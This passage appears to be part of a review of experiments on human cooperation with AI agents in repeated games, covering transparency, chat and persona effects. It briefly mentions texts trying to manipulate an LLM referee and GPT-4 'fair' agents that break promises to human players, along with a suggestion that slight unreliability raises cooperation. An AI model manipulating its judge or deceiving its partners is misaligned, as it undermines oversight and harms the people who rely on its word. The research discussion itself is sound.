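The results depended little on which model acted as referee, since two other models agreed with Claude on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. But having a referee made transparency unusually reliable, because no strategy could describe itself as fair and then take the money. A commenter on LessWrong warned that a text might win by manipulating the model reading it. The organisers rejected clear attempts to do this, but agents that meet outside a tournament can't count on anyone to check their texts.

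### Cooperating without calculating

People often judge each other by how they reach a decision as well as by the decision itself. A friend who agrees to help you move before asking how many boxes there are seems more dependable than one who asks first and then agrees. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak explained why in *Cooperate without looking* (2015). In their model, a player receives an envelope containing the size of the temptation to defect, and may look inside before choosing whether to cooperate. The partner sees whether the player looked and decides whether to continue the relationship.

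The reference game illustrates their argument if the temptation varies. Suppose one player's payoff for defecting on a cooperator is 37 in half the rounds and 100 in the rest, and the chance of another round is 0.8. The partner has the usual payoffs and permanently stops cooperating after a defection.

Cooperating throughout brings the player 150 points. Defecting brings the temptation, which is the number of points in the envelope, plus 68 points in later rounds, so defecting is better if the temptation is above 82. A player who looks in the envelope will cooperate when it contains 37 and defect when it contains 100. A player who doesn't look faces an average temptation of 68.5, which is below 82, and does best to cooperate.

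Cooperating with a player who looks at the temptation earns the partner 30 points when the temptation is small and 0 when it is large. That averages 15 points, less than the 17 from mutual defection. The partner should therefore cooperate only with players who don't look, which gives players a reason not to look.

Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand tested this idea in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). In one experiment, participants could choose whether to find out the exact cost of helping someone before they decided. In another, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they had decided. Observers trusted these uncalculating helpers more than those who had calculated first, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

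An agent that visibly calculates might lose this trust. If an LLM agent's written reasoning lists what it could gain by cheating and then rejects the idea, a reader learns that it cooperated this time, but also that it weighed whether cheating was worth it. The same agent might seem more trustworthy with its reasoning hidden. However, both papers are about people judging people, and observers may expect machines to calculate and not hold it against them.

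A machine's refusal to look could also be more convincing than a person's. The supplier could show the buyer that Sam has no access to other customers' offers for the same delivery slots. The buyer would then know that Sam couldn't weigh up a better offer, even without understanding how Sam chooses dates.

The drawback is that an agent that never looks will also cooperate when its owner would badly want it to defect. If the temptations in the example were 37 and 200, they would average 118.5, well above 82, and a player who didn't look would do better to defect. Companies whose agents negotiate for them may face rare but very large temptations, so they could have good reason to let their agents calculate.

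The same reasoning explains why cooperation under a penalty reveals little about an agent's character. Suppose half of all agents are kind and always cooperate, and the other half are selfish. In a single round of the reference game without a fine, only the kind ones cooperate, so an agent that cooperates must be kind. With a fine of 20 points for defecting, both types cooperate, so the chance that a cooperator is kind remains 50 percent. Sam's punctuality under a penalty clause is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave in situations the contract doesn't cover.

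### When being readable backfires

A machine programmed to cooperate whatever happens is the purest example of an uncalculating cooperator. Its partners have every reason to trust it, but selfish ones also have an incentive to exploit it. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak's model doesn't capture this risk, because the partner chooses only whether to continue the relationship and cannot exploit the other player.

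Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw that FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, since this gives up 7 points a round in the reference game. They designed PrudentBot to collect those points. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone.

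They defend this with a deliberately silly example. If you have a cold, the virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, and you could return the favour by infecting your friends. Nobody feels obliged to, because the virus isn't responding to anything you might do. People who exploit a cooperative machine may reason in much the same way, though few would apply the argument to a cooperative person.

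The repeated reference game shows who gains from being readable. The table gives a machine's expected total payoff when there is a 0.8 chance of another round after each one. A wary partner who can't read the machine's rule always defects, and a trusting one plays grim trigger. A selfish partner who can read the rule chooses the best response to it.

| Machine's rule | Wary partner, can't read it | Trusting partner, can't read it | Selfish partner, can read it |
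|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 68 | 150 | 150 |
| Always defects | 85 | 105 | 85 |

Among these rules, only grim trigger can benefit from being read. It more than doubles its total with a wary partner, who learns that it will return cooperation and punish defection. Unconditional cooperation never gains from being read, and it loses all its points if the partner would otherwise have trusted it. A partner who values the machine's points at a quarter of their own wouldn't exploit it, but von Schenk and colleagues found that people gave almost no weight to a machine's earnings when no human received them.

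If this reasoning applies to people, revealing a machine's rule should increase cooperation when the machine reciprocates and reduce it when the machine always gives way. An experiment that combined both kinds of machine could find no average effect even if transparency mattered a great deal. Suppose the supplier instructed Sam to accept any date the buyer asked for, and published that instruction. The buyer would have no reason to be candid about its own slack. If the published instruction were instead to be as candid as the buyer had been in the last negotiation, the buyer would know before the first email that hiding slack would make Sam less candid next time.

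## Does opacity itself lower people's cooperation with machines?

Researchers have measured the machine penalty many times, but they have rarely tested whether showing people a machine's rule changes how they treat it.

### What a clean test needs

To test whether opacity itself lowers cooperation, researchers can show the machine's rule or goal to a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare how often each half cooperates. The machine must behave the same way towards both halves, because people respond to its moves as well as to explanations of them. All the participants must also know that their partner is a machine, or identity opacity will change along with the other kinds.

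The experiment should include at least two rules, since revealing a rule is likely to raise cooperation with a machine that reciprocates and lower it with one that always gives way. If each person makes a single decision, the experiment needs nearly 400 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in cooperation from 50 to 40 percent, which is about the size of the penalty in the false-label experiment.

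Even then, cooperation could rise for two reasons. Seeing the rule helps people predict the machine's moves, and it may also make them more comfortable with a partner they feel they understand. Researchers could separate these effects by asking participants to predict the machine's next move. If seeing the rule increased cooperation even among people who could already predict the machine correctly, better prediction couldn't be the reason.

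Better prediction may not change many decisions. In the repeated reference game, cooperation is worthwhile for a selfish player who sees at least a 27 percent chance of facing grim trigger, so seeing the rule only confirms the choice of someone who already puts that chance at 50 percent. In the first experiments by Karpus and colleagues, most participants expected the AI to cooperate. Those games lasted a single round, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many people would be willing to trust a machine without seeing its rule.

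None of the experiments below meets all these conditions.

### Teammates that state their strategy

The closest attempt is by Tulli, Correia and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Agents’ Transparency on Teamwork*. Each participant formed a band with two artificial agents and tried to release five albums. Before every album except the first, each player invested either in their instrument, which improved the album for everyone, or in marketing, which raised only their own profit. This made the game a public goods game with four chances to cooperate. (The researchers rigged it so that the band always won.)

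Both agents followed the same rule, which was either to always invest in their instrument, to invest only after an album had failed (the "individualistic" rule), or to play tit-for-tat with the participant. In one condition the agents announced their rule in speech bubbles, for example "My strategy is to always improve the instrument." In the other they announced only what they were doing in that round.

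Stating the rule had no detectable effect on how often people defected (p = 0.57). There was also no sign that the effect depended on which rule the agents followed, although theory predicts it should.

The analysis included only 80 people, so it is weak evidence that transparency doesn't matter. Judging by how much participants varied, the margin of error is about ±11 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the machine penalty.

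The agents' statements did seem to affect what people thought of them. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Agents' rule | Trust, rule stated | Trust, rule not stated | Felt part of the group, rule stated | Felt part of the group, rule not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 4.90 | 5.98 | 4.15 | 5.19 |
| Cooperate only after a failure | 4.89 | 3.81 | 5.06 | 3.32 |
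| Tit-for-tat | 5.51 | 4.95 | 5.27 | 3.98 |

Individualistic and tit-for-tat agents were rated higher when they stated their rule, while agents that always cooperated were rated lower. This overall pattern was statistically significant for both ratings. Within individual rules, the only significant difference was that people felt more part of a group with individualistic agents that explained themselves. An agent that invests in marketing may look greedy until people learn that it will help again after a failure.

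The lower trust in declared cooperators is harder to explain. If people had seen them as easy to exploit, we would expect trust to stay the same and defection to rise. People may have found the promise too good to be true, or the difference may be due to chance, since the figure of 5.98 comes from six people.

The experiment also has problems that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Tulli and colleagues ran the two conditions separately instead of assigning people to them at random. They recruited 60 people for each, but after removing those who didn't finish or failed checks, they had 52 in the condition with stated rules and only 28 in the other. So the two groups may have differed in more than what the agents told them. (The six reported subgroup sizes, which range from 6 to 17, add up to 69 instead of 80.) The agents that didn't state their rule still announced every move, so an attentive participant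 could have worked out some of the rules.

### One language model under two machine labels

In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played three 50-round prisoner's dilemma games for money. The partner was always GPT-4 Turbo, but the researchers introduced it once as a human, once as an LLM agent and once as a "rule-based" AI. They described the rule-based AI's decisions as interpretable and predictable because it followed rules written by expert programmers.

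If people cooperate less with machines because they are black boxes, participants should have cooperated more under the rule-based label than under the LLM label. On average, they cooperated 47.5 percent of the time under the rule-based label, 47.7 percent under the LLM label and 54 percent under the human label. The margin of error for the difference between the two machine labels is about 6 percentage points. Yet 18 of the 30 participants (60 percent) called the rule-based agent more reliable. That majority could be chance, but it shows that someone can consider a machine reliable without cooperating with it more.

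The researchers told participants that experts could interpret the rule-based agent, but didn't show them its logic or code. The experiment therefore tested the effect of being told that a machine is interpretable, rather than the effect of being able to read its rules.

Men and women also differed in a way the averages don't show. Men cooperated 42 percent of the time under the rule-based label and 51 percent under the LLM label, while women cooperated 53 percent of the time under the rule-based label and about 44 percent under the LLM label. (The paper gives the last figure as 42.4 percent, but this doesn't fit its own overall average and is identical to the men's figure for the rule-based label.) There were only 15 people of each sex, so this needs replication. If the result replicates, the same description of a machine can encourage some people to cooperate and discourage others.

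In interviews afterwards, participants said they had treated the two supposed machines differently. They said they had defected early against the rule-based agent to find out how it punished defection, and one was confident of being able to "identify its pattern". They were more cautious with the LLM agent. One feared that it would label them as someone who betrays, making cooperation hard to restore. People did cooperate more under the LLM label in the early rounds, but this cooperation fell sharply after about round 15.

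These comments suggest something close to the opposite of the black-box explanation. People were inclined to test a machine that seemed to follow fixed rules, and were careful with one that seemed able to form an opinion of them. This fits Capraro and Halpern's idea that people cooperate partly because they believe others can read them. It is only a suggestion, though, because people explained their choices afterwards and the average cooperation rates were the same.

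### When people know the machine's goal

Not knowing a machine's motives may affect people's cooperation more than not knowing how it makes decisions. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had 1,847 people play ten repeated prisoner's dilemmas each. Some played against other people. Others played against an algorithm and knew either that it mimicked human behaviour or that it maximised its own profit. The mimicking algorithm sampled its moves from what a human player had done in similar situations.

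The table gives the percentage of games in which people cooperated in the first round, leaving out each person's first three games.

| Chance of another round | Against a person | Against the mimic | Against the profit-maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41 | 26 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 53 | 30 | 8 |
| 0.85 | 77 | 65 | 57 |

People cooperated least with the algorithm they knew was maximising its profit, but the two algorithms also behaved differently. The profit-maximiser never cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 0.40 or 0.55, and always cooperated in that round when the chance was 0.85. By the fourth game, participants were responding to how the algorithms had behaved as well as to what they had read about them.

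The first game is more informative, because participants had not yet seen their partner move. More than half began by cooperating, whichever partner they had. Based on a straight line fitted to all ten games, first-game cooperation was about 9 points lower with the profit-maximiser than with the mimic. This probably exaggerates the difference, since cooperation with the profit-maximiser fell steeply after the first game. Knowing the goal may have made people slightly less cooperative, but most of the gap in the table at the two lower chances came from experience.

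The profit-maximiser opened by cooperating, but when the chance of another round was 0.85, people averaged 87 points a round against it, while it earned 56. Some participants were evidently exploiting a partner whose goal they knew and whose cooperation they had seen.

The experiment can't show whether hiding a goal lowers cooperation, because the researchers told everyone the algorithm's goal. It compares two known goals, and people might treat an algorithm with an unknown goal like either of these or differently from both. The researchers also didn't say what happened to the algorithm's earnings, so participants knew its goal but not who would benefit. If disclosing a selfish goal reduces cooperation, a supplier that had told Sam to get the best possible deal would have a reason not to disclose that instruction.

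The comparison between people and the mimic is cleaner, because the mimic played much as people did and participants knew that it copied human behaviour. Yet they at first cooperated 11 to 23 percentage points less often with it than with a person. Knowing roughly how a machine decides therefore doesn't remove the gap, although "mimics human behaviour" is far from a full account of its decision rule.

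### When people can see the whole rule

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) told 100 students that they would play against a robot that used grim trigger, tested whether they understood this, and showed them the robot's next move before each decision. Given the payoffs, cooperating was worthwhile only if the chance of another round was above 0.5.

Cooperation in the first round rose from 9.5 percent when the chance of another round was 0.1 to 76 percent when it was 0.7. People responded to this chance much more strongly than they do in experiments with human partners. People can therefore cooperate very little or a great deal with a machine whose rule they can fully see, depending largely on whether that rule makes cooperation profitable.

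Every participant saw the rule, so the experiment can't show how much seeing it contributed to their cooperation. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan told players that they faced a programmed opponent but not that it played tit-for-tat. Comparing the two experiments wouldn't isolate the effect of seeing the rule either, because they used different rules and took place more than forty years apart.

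Full information didn't make everyone play well. Just over half of the students cooperated at least once after they had defected, although a robot playing grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. Others cooperated at first and then defected, apparently trying to guess the final round and take the higher payoff before the robot could punish them.

Hiding a rule can mislead people more seriously. In *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior*, participants played about 50 rounds against a computer that used tit-for-tat 80 percent of the time. The researchers didn't tell them this, and some said afterwards that they had thought the computer responded at random and they couldn't influence it. Participants cooperated less with the computer than with other people.

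Process opacity could most plausibly reduce cooperation by keeping players from realising that the machine responds to them, even if they don't fear or dislike it. Someone who believes that a partner moves at random has no reason to cooperate for future benefit. But if that partner is playing tit-for-tat, constant defection in the repeated reference game earns 45 points less on average than steady cooperation. The evidence that opacity has this effect is still only a few interviews, because the researchers never told any players the rule to see whether cooperation rose.

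People can also learn a hidden rule by playing. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 experiments with computer players and found that people often learn to exploit them even if they know little about the algorithm at first. Presumably people could also learn that a machine returns cooperation, so if ignorance of the rule caused most of the machine penalty, the penalty should shrink as the game goes on. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found no sign of this over 50 rounds, which counts against the black-box explanation, though their bot adapted to each player, which made its rule harder to learn.

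### Explaining agents whose interests conflict

Most research on explaining AI decisions assumes that the person and the system want the same result. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) presents explanations designed for games where players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete.

Their method simulates the rest of the game, or its next turn, many times. To explain a move, it calculates how much each player can expect to gain or lose from it. To explain the relationship between two players, it measures the correlation between their payoffs across the simulations. A strong positive correlation means they tend to do well together, and a strong negative one means one tends to gain when the other loses. The method doesn't require access to an agent's internal workings, and the researchers applied it to agents running on GPT-4, which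 they treated as a black box. The method can therefore reduce motive opacity without reducing process opacity.

In one study, 33 graduate students in computer science read conversations between three robbery suspects, each played by an LLM agent. The suspects exchanged private messages and would then declare one another innocent or guilty. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing an explanation. Afterwards, 73 percent had moved towards sending the message that the simulations favoured, and 59 percent had moved in the predicted direction when judging which of the other agents was friendlier and more trustworthy.

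The students judged possible messages but didn't play the game, so it is unclear whether they would have cooperated more. No group answered the questions twice without an explanation, and some students may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it. The explanations seem to influence whom people trust. But if one suspect is a con artist, a good explanation should make people cooperate with that suspect less, so an average rise in cooperation would be the wrong measure of success.

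More recent experiments on cooperation don't isolate opacity either. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (the 2026 study of small groups) varied the label and strategy of an artificial group member, but the researchers never told participants the strategy. Anwar and Georgalos found that a chat before each game raised cooperation with GPT-5.2 from 49 to 84 percent. Participants could discuss their plans with the model, but the researchers didn't disclose any rule behind its choices. People can therefore cooperate at high rates despite process opacity, although the chat may have reduced motive opacity by letting them ask what the model intended to do.

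### What carries over from advice and services

The black-box explanation has more support in research on whether people accept advice and services from algorithms. *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* lists transparency and performance among the features of an algorithm that affect trust. In the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people reported more trust in a system with interactive explanations than in one with static ones, but the study didn't measure cooperation.

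Some of the best evidence comes from medical AI. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found that people were less willing to use an algorithm than a doctor partly because they felt they understood the algorithm less well. Much of this difference arose because people overestimated how well they understood the doctor's decisions. Brief explanations made people feel that they understood the algorithm better and made them more willing to use it. Their willingness therefore depended partly on how well they felt they understood the algorithm, which can differ from how well they actually understood it.

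In the experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), some participants watched an algorithm make forecasts before choosing whether to rely on it or on a human. They were less likely to choose the algorithm than participants who hadn't watched it, even if they had seen it do better than the human, because they had also seen it make mistakes. Having more information about the algorithm's performance made them less willing to use it. The experiments did not test whether people dislike black boxes, although algorithm aversion is sometimes cited as further evidence that they do.

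Qin and colleagues' (2025) meta-analysis of 163 studies found that people tend to prefer AI to humans when they consider the AI more capable and also feel that the task doesn't require attention to them as individuals. If either condition is missing, they tend to prefer a human. Neither condition is about whether people can see how the AI works, so they can welcome an opaque system or reject a transparent one.

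These findings apply best to games where fear is the only obstacle to cooperation. A player in a stag hunt wants to know whether the partner will cooperate, much as a patient wants to know whether a machine's diagnosis is right. An explanation that makes the machine seem more dependable could make both more willing to rely on it. The same applies to the first player in a trust game.

An explanation is less useful to the second player, who already knows what the machine did. In Karpus and colleagues' experiment, the American second players who exploited the AI already knew it had cooperated.

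Conflicting interests also make explanations less believable. A hospital usually has little to gain by misleading a patient about how a diagnostic program works, but a supplier may profit if the buyer wrongly believes that Sam's first offer is its best. So the buyer must judge whether an explanation of Sam's offer is honest as well as whether it makes sense.

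## What raises cooperation with a partner known to be a machine?

Researchers have tried to raise cooperation with machines by having people talk with them, giving the machines different characters, and letting players reward or punish each other. People have reason to doubt what a machine says about itself when interests conflict, but conversation could still help because they can compare what the machine says it will do with what it does next, and because talking to it may lead them to make promises of their own.

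If a method raises people's cooperation with machines and with each other equally, the gap between the two stays the same. The gap can also close because people cooperate less with each other, even if they cooperate no more with machines.

### One conversation before the game

In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, 180 people played repeated reference games against GPT-5.2, knowing that it was an AI, and 54 played with other people. Some of those facing GPT-5.2 couldn't chat with it, some had three minutes to chat before each game, and some had two minutes before every round. The human pairs chatted before every round.

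The table shows how often participants cooperated and an estimate of how many followed each strategy. The estimate is the mix of strategies that best fits everyone's moves, allowing for occasional mistakes.

| | AI, no chat | AI, chat before each game | AI, chat before every round | Human, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, all rounds | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Cooperated, first rounds | 58% | 92% | 89% | 83% |
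| Cooperated, last three games | 55% | 84% | 83% | 80% |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Other strategies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

A single chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added less than one point. Most of the increase was already present in the first round of each game. GPT-5.2 opened nearly every game by cooperating, with or without chat, so the first-round difference came from the people.

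Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one chat was enough because the model was predictable. In 98 percent of the chats before a game, GPT-5.2 stated a rule for how it would play, and in about half of them the rule was tit-for-tat. It nearly always played as it had said it would. Because it rarely defected first, there was little lost cooperation for later chats to restore.

In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, pairs of people did benefit from further chats. They cooperated 79 percent of the time with one chat and 90 percent with a chat before every round. But one move in ten came out as its opposite, which gave players misunderstandings to clear up. Anwar and Georgalos's experiment had no such errors and no human pairs who chatted only once, so the difference between the two experiments may have little to do with the AI.

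Without conversation, the machine's good behaviour was not enough to secure cooperation. An estimated 40 percent of the participants who couldn't chat always defected, although GPT-5.2 answered defection with defection. Always defecting against a tit-for-tat player lowers a player's expected score by 45 points per game.

Some of them learned this by playing. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34 percent in the first three games to 52 percent in the last three. With a chat before each game, the share was already 79 percent in the first three games. Chat probably raised cooperation partly because people learned at the start what they would otherwise have had to find out by playing.

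Chatting before a game also let participants commit themselves. They promised something in 39 percent of the chats and proposed cooperating in 46 percent. Research on groups of people suggests that discussion raises cooperation largely because people feel bound by their promises. The experiment can't separate the effect of hearing the machine's rule from the effect of making a promise to it.

Participants who chatted before every round cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with a person, but this difference was on the edge of statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The human pairs also had only 40 seconds for each chat. They played in Birmingham, as did the participants without chat, while the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster. The difference in city is unlikely to explain a 35-point effect, but it could explain an 8-point one.

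### Did people become unconditional cooperators?

When players chatted before every round, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a person and unconditional cooperation with the AI. People may have trusted the AI so completely that they stopped monitoring its choices.

The evidence for a shift from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation is thin. These strategies and grim trigger all produce the same moves until someone defects, and only 16 percent of rounds followed a defection when people chatted with the AI every time. The rise in unconditional cooperation, from 15 to 40 percent, just missed statistical significance, although the fall in tit-for-tat was clear.

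When cooperation with the AI broke down in this condition, the person had defected first in 95 percent of cases, so most of the AI's defections were probably retaliation. People didn't punish the AI in 68 percent of the cases in which it defected. But someone who defects, accepts the AI's retaliation and goes back to cooperating looks like an unconditional cooperator in this analysis, even though they might have retaliated if the AI had defected first.

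Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. Their breakdown by speaker shows that this finding is mostly about GPT-5.2. With chat before every round, the model threatened punishment in about 544 chats and the participants in about 14. Some of the model's threats may also have been warnings about the next offence, in which case it didn't break them by leaving the last one unpunished.

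In the reference game, defecting loses points on average even against a partner that punishes only half of all defections. Defecting once gains 7 points, but a one-half chance of retaliation in the next round brings an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.5 × 30, or 12 points.

### Messages from an older bot, and in single rounds

Machines could benefit from talking even without a language model. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, extended S++, the bot that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues later used in their false-label experiment. The new version, S#, could also send stock phrases describing its current strategy, such as "Let's cooperate". When its partner proposed a plan, S# favoured strategies that fitted that plan.

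In the final study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games, including chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, for pairs of people and for people paired with S#. S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and people sent more praise, so friendliness can't have been the main reason for the increase. S# usually carried out the plans it proposed, while a sizeable share of participants broke some of their commitments.

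In the study, the computer screen hid whether the partner was a person or a machine, and many participants couldn't tell. The study therefore shows that a machine's messages can raise cooperation, but not that they do so when people know a machine is sending them.

Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025), in *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, tested whether communication raises cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Their 192 participants played against a person or a language model, and half could communicate first. Communication made participants 88 percent more likely to cooperate with both kinds of partner, but it did not close the gap between the two. Across this experiment and a 30-round one without communication, participants cooperated about 10 to 15 percentage points less with language models than with people.

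This study gives better evidence than Anwar and Georgalos on whether conversation removes the machine penalty, because it also had people play people without communicating. However, with 192 participants, it is too small to rule out a moderate difference between the effects of talking to a person and talking to a machine.

The number of rounds may also matter. In a single round, people have to decide whether to keep an agreement before they can see whether the machine keeps it.

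### A fair machine that sometimes breaks its word

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports an experiment, first described in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, that varied the machine's character. The participants, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities, each played ten single-round prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner every time. In every game, the two players sent each other two messages before deciding.

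The agents ran on GPT-4 and differed only in the persona their prompt described. The cooperative agent sought the best joint outcome, the selfish agent sought the best outcome for itself, and the fair agent balanced the two, giving slightly more weight to its own outcome. None of the prompts specified which move to make or whether to keep promises.

People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents, and nearly a full standard deviation less with selfish ones.

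The result for cooperative agents is surprising because these agents kept all their promises, and participants rated them more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners. Participants also thought the cooperative agents' messages were better than those of the fair agents. When asked to guess how other participants had behaved, some expected people to return the agents' kindness and some expected people to exploit it.

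Participants cooperated with fair agents as often as with humans overall, but they broke their promises to fair agents more often. Cooperation was probably equal because participants reached more agreements with fair agents than with humans.

#### Does breaking promises help?

The fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected. The researchers plotted each participant's cooperation rate against how often the agents that participant met had broken their promises, and fitted a curve to the points:

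2.87*x* − 9.65*x*² + 5.96*x*³

Here *x* is the share of promises broken, and a higher point on the curve means more cooperation. The curve rises at first, peaks when agents break about 18 percent of their promises, and then falls steeply. Designers who followed it would make their machines slightly unreliable.

The researchers describe their findings as correlational, and there is good reason not to read the curve as cause and effect. They assigned personas to the agents, and the broken promises followed from the personas. Most agents at the left end of the curve have the cooperative persona, most at the right end have the selfish one, and the fair agents fall in between. The curve therefore largely repeats the comparison between personas, which also differed in what they wrote and when they cooperated.

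The participant could also have influenced the agent. Each agent chose its move after reading the participant's messages, and human annotators judged that fair agents broke agreements mostly to avoid risk or inequality. A participant who sounded evasive might have made the agent more likely to defect, and might have been less cooperative whatever the agent did.

One suggested link between broken promises and cooperation is perceived intelligence. People saw agents that broke promises as more intelligent, and they cooperated more with agents they saw as more intelligent. But the correlation between broken promises and perceived intelligence was only 0.11. A direct test would keep the agent and its messages the same and have a program randomly break, say, none, a tenth or a third of its promises.

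The researchers suggest that fair agents resemble people who are willing to cooperate but stop when others don't. People may therefore be responding to the agent's unwillingness to put up with everything. Its broken promises could be a side effect of that quality, and needn't be attractive in themselves.

### Why people exploited one cooperative machine and not the other

GPT-5.2 cooperated in nearly every opening round, and people who talked to it cooperated in return. The cooperative GPT-4 agents treated people at least as well, but people took advantage of them. These results are easier to reconcile when we compare how the machines responded to defection.

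GPT-5.2 cooperated conditionally. In the games without chat, it punished almost every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. When it could chat before a game, it threatened punishment in over 95 percent of the chats. The cooperative GPT-4 agents, by contrast, kept cooperating whatever people did.

GPT-5.2's conditions for cooperating mattered because the game was repeated. Someone who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating gains 7 points but loses an average of 24 in the next round, whereas they would lose nothing against an unconditional cooperator. The Chinese students also met a new partner each time, so none of the agents could punish them later.

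So the British participants, unlike the students, had a selfish reason to cooperate with their machine. The lack of such a reason explains why people exploited the cooperative GPT-4 agents, but not why they treated the fair ones better, because the fair agents couldn't retaliate in a later round either.

Capraro and Halpern's theory of readable players offers one possible answer. A fair agent read the participant's messages before choosing, and could defect if they suggested the participant was about to defect. Participants who believed this had a reason to cooperate even in a single round. They didn't have that reason with an agent that would cooperate whatever their messages revealed. Nobody asked participants whether they believed the fair agent could respond this way, so this explanation is a guess.

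The experiments also differed in their models, prompts and participants' countries, any of which could have contributed. But a comparison within Anwar and Georgalos's experiment supports the same reading. The model reciprocated with and without chat, yet many people always defected when there was no chat. To secure cooperation, a machine apparently has to respond to defection, and its partner has to know that it will.

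### Rewards and punishments

A machine's threat works by changing the payoff from defection. Researchers can change that payoff more openly by letting players pay to reward or punish one another. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, with nearly 2,000 people playing a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally, so players got back 0.4 tokens for each token they contributed.

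Everyone in these groups was human, but the researchers told some participants that their three partners were machines and told others the truth. Any difference between the two kinds of group therefore came from what people believed and how the group then developed.

| What players could see and do | How much less people gave with supposed machines (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens |
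| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 tokens |
| Also reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 tokens |
| Also punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 tokens |
| Also reward and punish others | −1.5 to 2.3 tokens |

Rewards and punishments each raised people's contributions with partners they thought were machines, but also raised contributions with partners they knew were human, so the gap between the two remained. The gap disappeared only when rewards and punishments were combined.

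Compared with rewards or punishments alone, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among people who thought their partners were machines, but lowered them by 1 token among people who knew their partners were human. That fall could be due to chance, but it accounts for over a third of the narrowing of the gap between the two groups. A designer who cares about total cooperation therefore has less reason to use both than one who cares only about equal treatment.

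Makovi and colleagues looked for an explanation in how players used punishments and rewards. Punishment was rare everywhere, at 2 to 4 percent of opportunities. Rewards were common, but players gave them to supposed machines less often. When only rewards were available, players rewarded known humans 73 percent of the time and supposed machines 47 percent.

People who knew their partners were human kept their contributions steady after receiving rewards. Those who thought their partners were machines tended to contribute less after two or three rewards, as if checking whether the machines would keep rewarding smaller contributions. They stopped doing this when punishment was also possible. If this interpretation is right, the possibility of punishment kept people from testing the machines, even though punishment was rarely used.

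The researchers found this pattern after looking at the data, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' study reported testing a supposedly rule-based agent in a similar way.

In a group told about machines, all four members believed it, so each may have given less because of the label and then less again on seeing how little the others gave. The gap therefore reflects how a whole group develops under a false belief, and it can be larger than any one person's reluctance to cooperate with a machine. A group containing real machines might develop differently, because machines wouldn't give less on learning that their partners were machines unless somebody had built them to.

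### Would people choose to stay with the machine?

In all these experiments, players had to keep the same partner for at least one round. Outside the laboratory, people can often stop using a machine they dislike. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied what makes people stay with a machine partner.

The 501 participants played Coins, a game in which two players of different colours move around a room picking up coins. In the standard version, a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The two do best together if each takes only coins of their own colour, but each is always tempted to take every coin.

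The researchers trained agents with two of the Social Value Orientation targets described earlier, 0° (selfish) and 45° (equal shares). For half of the agents, they replaced 50 percent of the moves with random ones. In the first study, people rated the 45° agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the agents without the added random moves as more competent than those with them, even though each round lasted only a minute and nobody had explained the agents' goals.

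People preferred both 45° agents to both selfish ones. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the less competent one, which took fewer of their coins.

In the last study, 301 people played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their ratings of the agent's warmth and competence predicted this choice better than the score did. People therefore seem to judge a machine by what it appears to be trying to do as well as by how well they scored with it.

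However, people can want to keep a partner without treating it well. The Chinese students liked the cooperative agents but exploited them. A selfish player would choose to stay with a machine that never retaliates. Warmth may help a company's agent keep its customers without making them more honest with it.

### What became less opaque?

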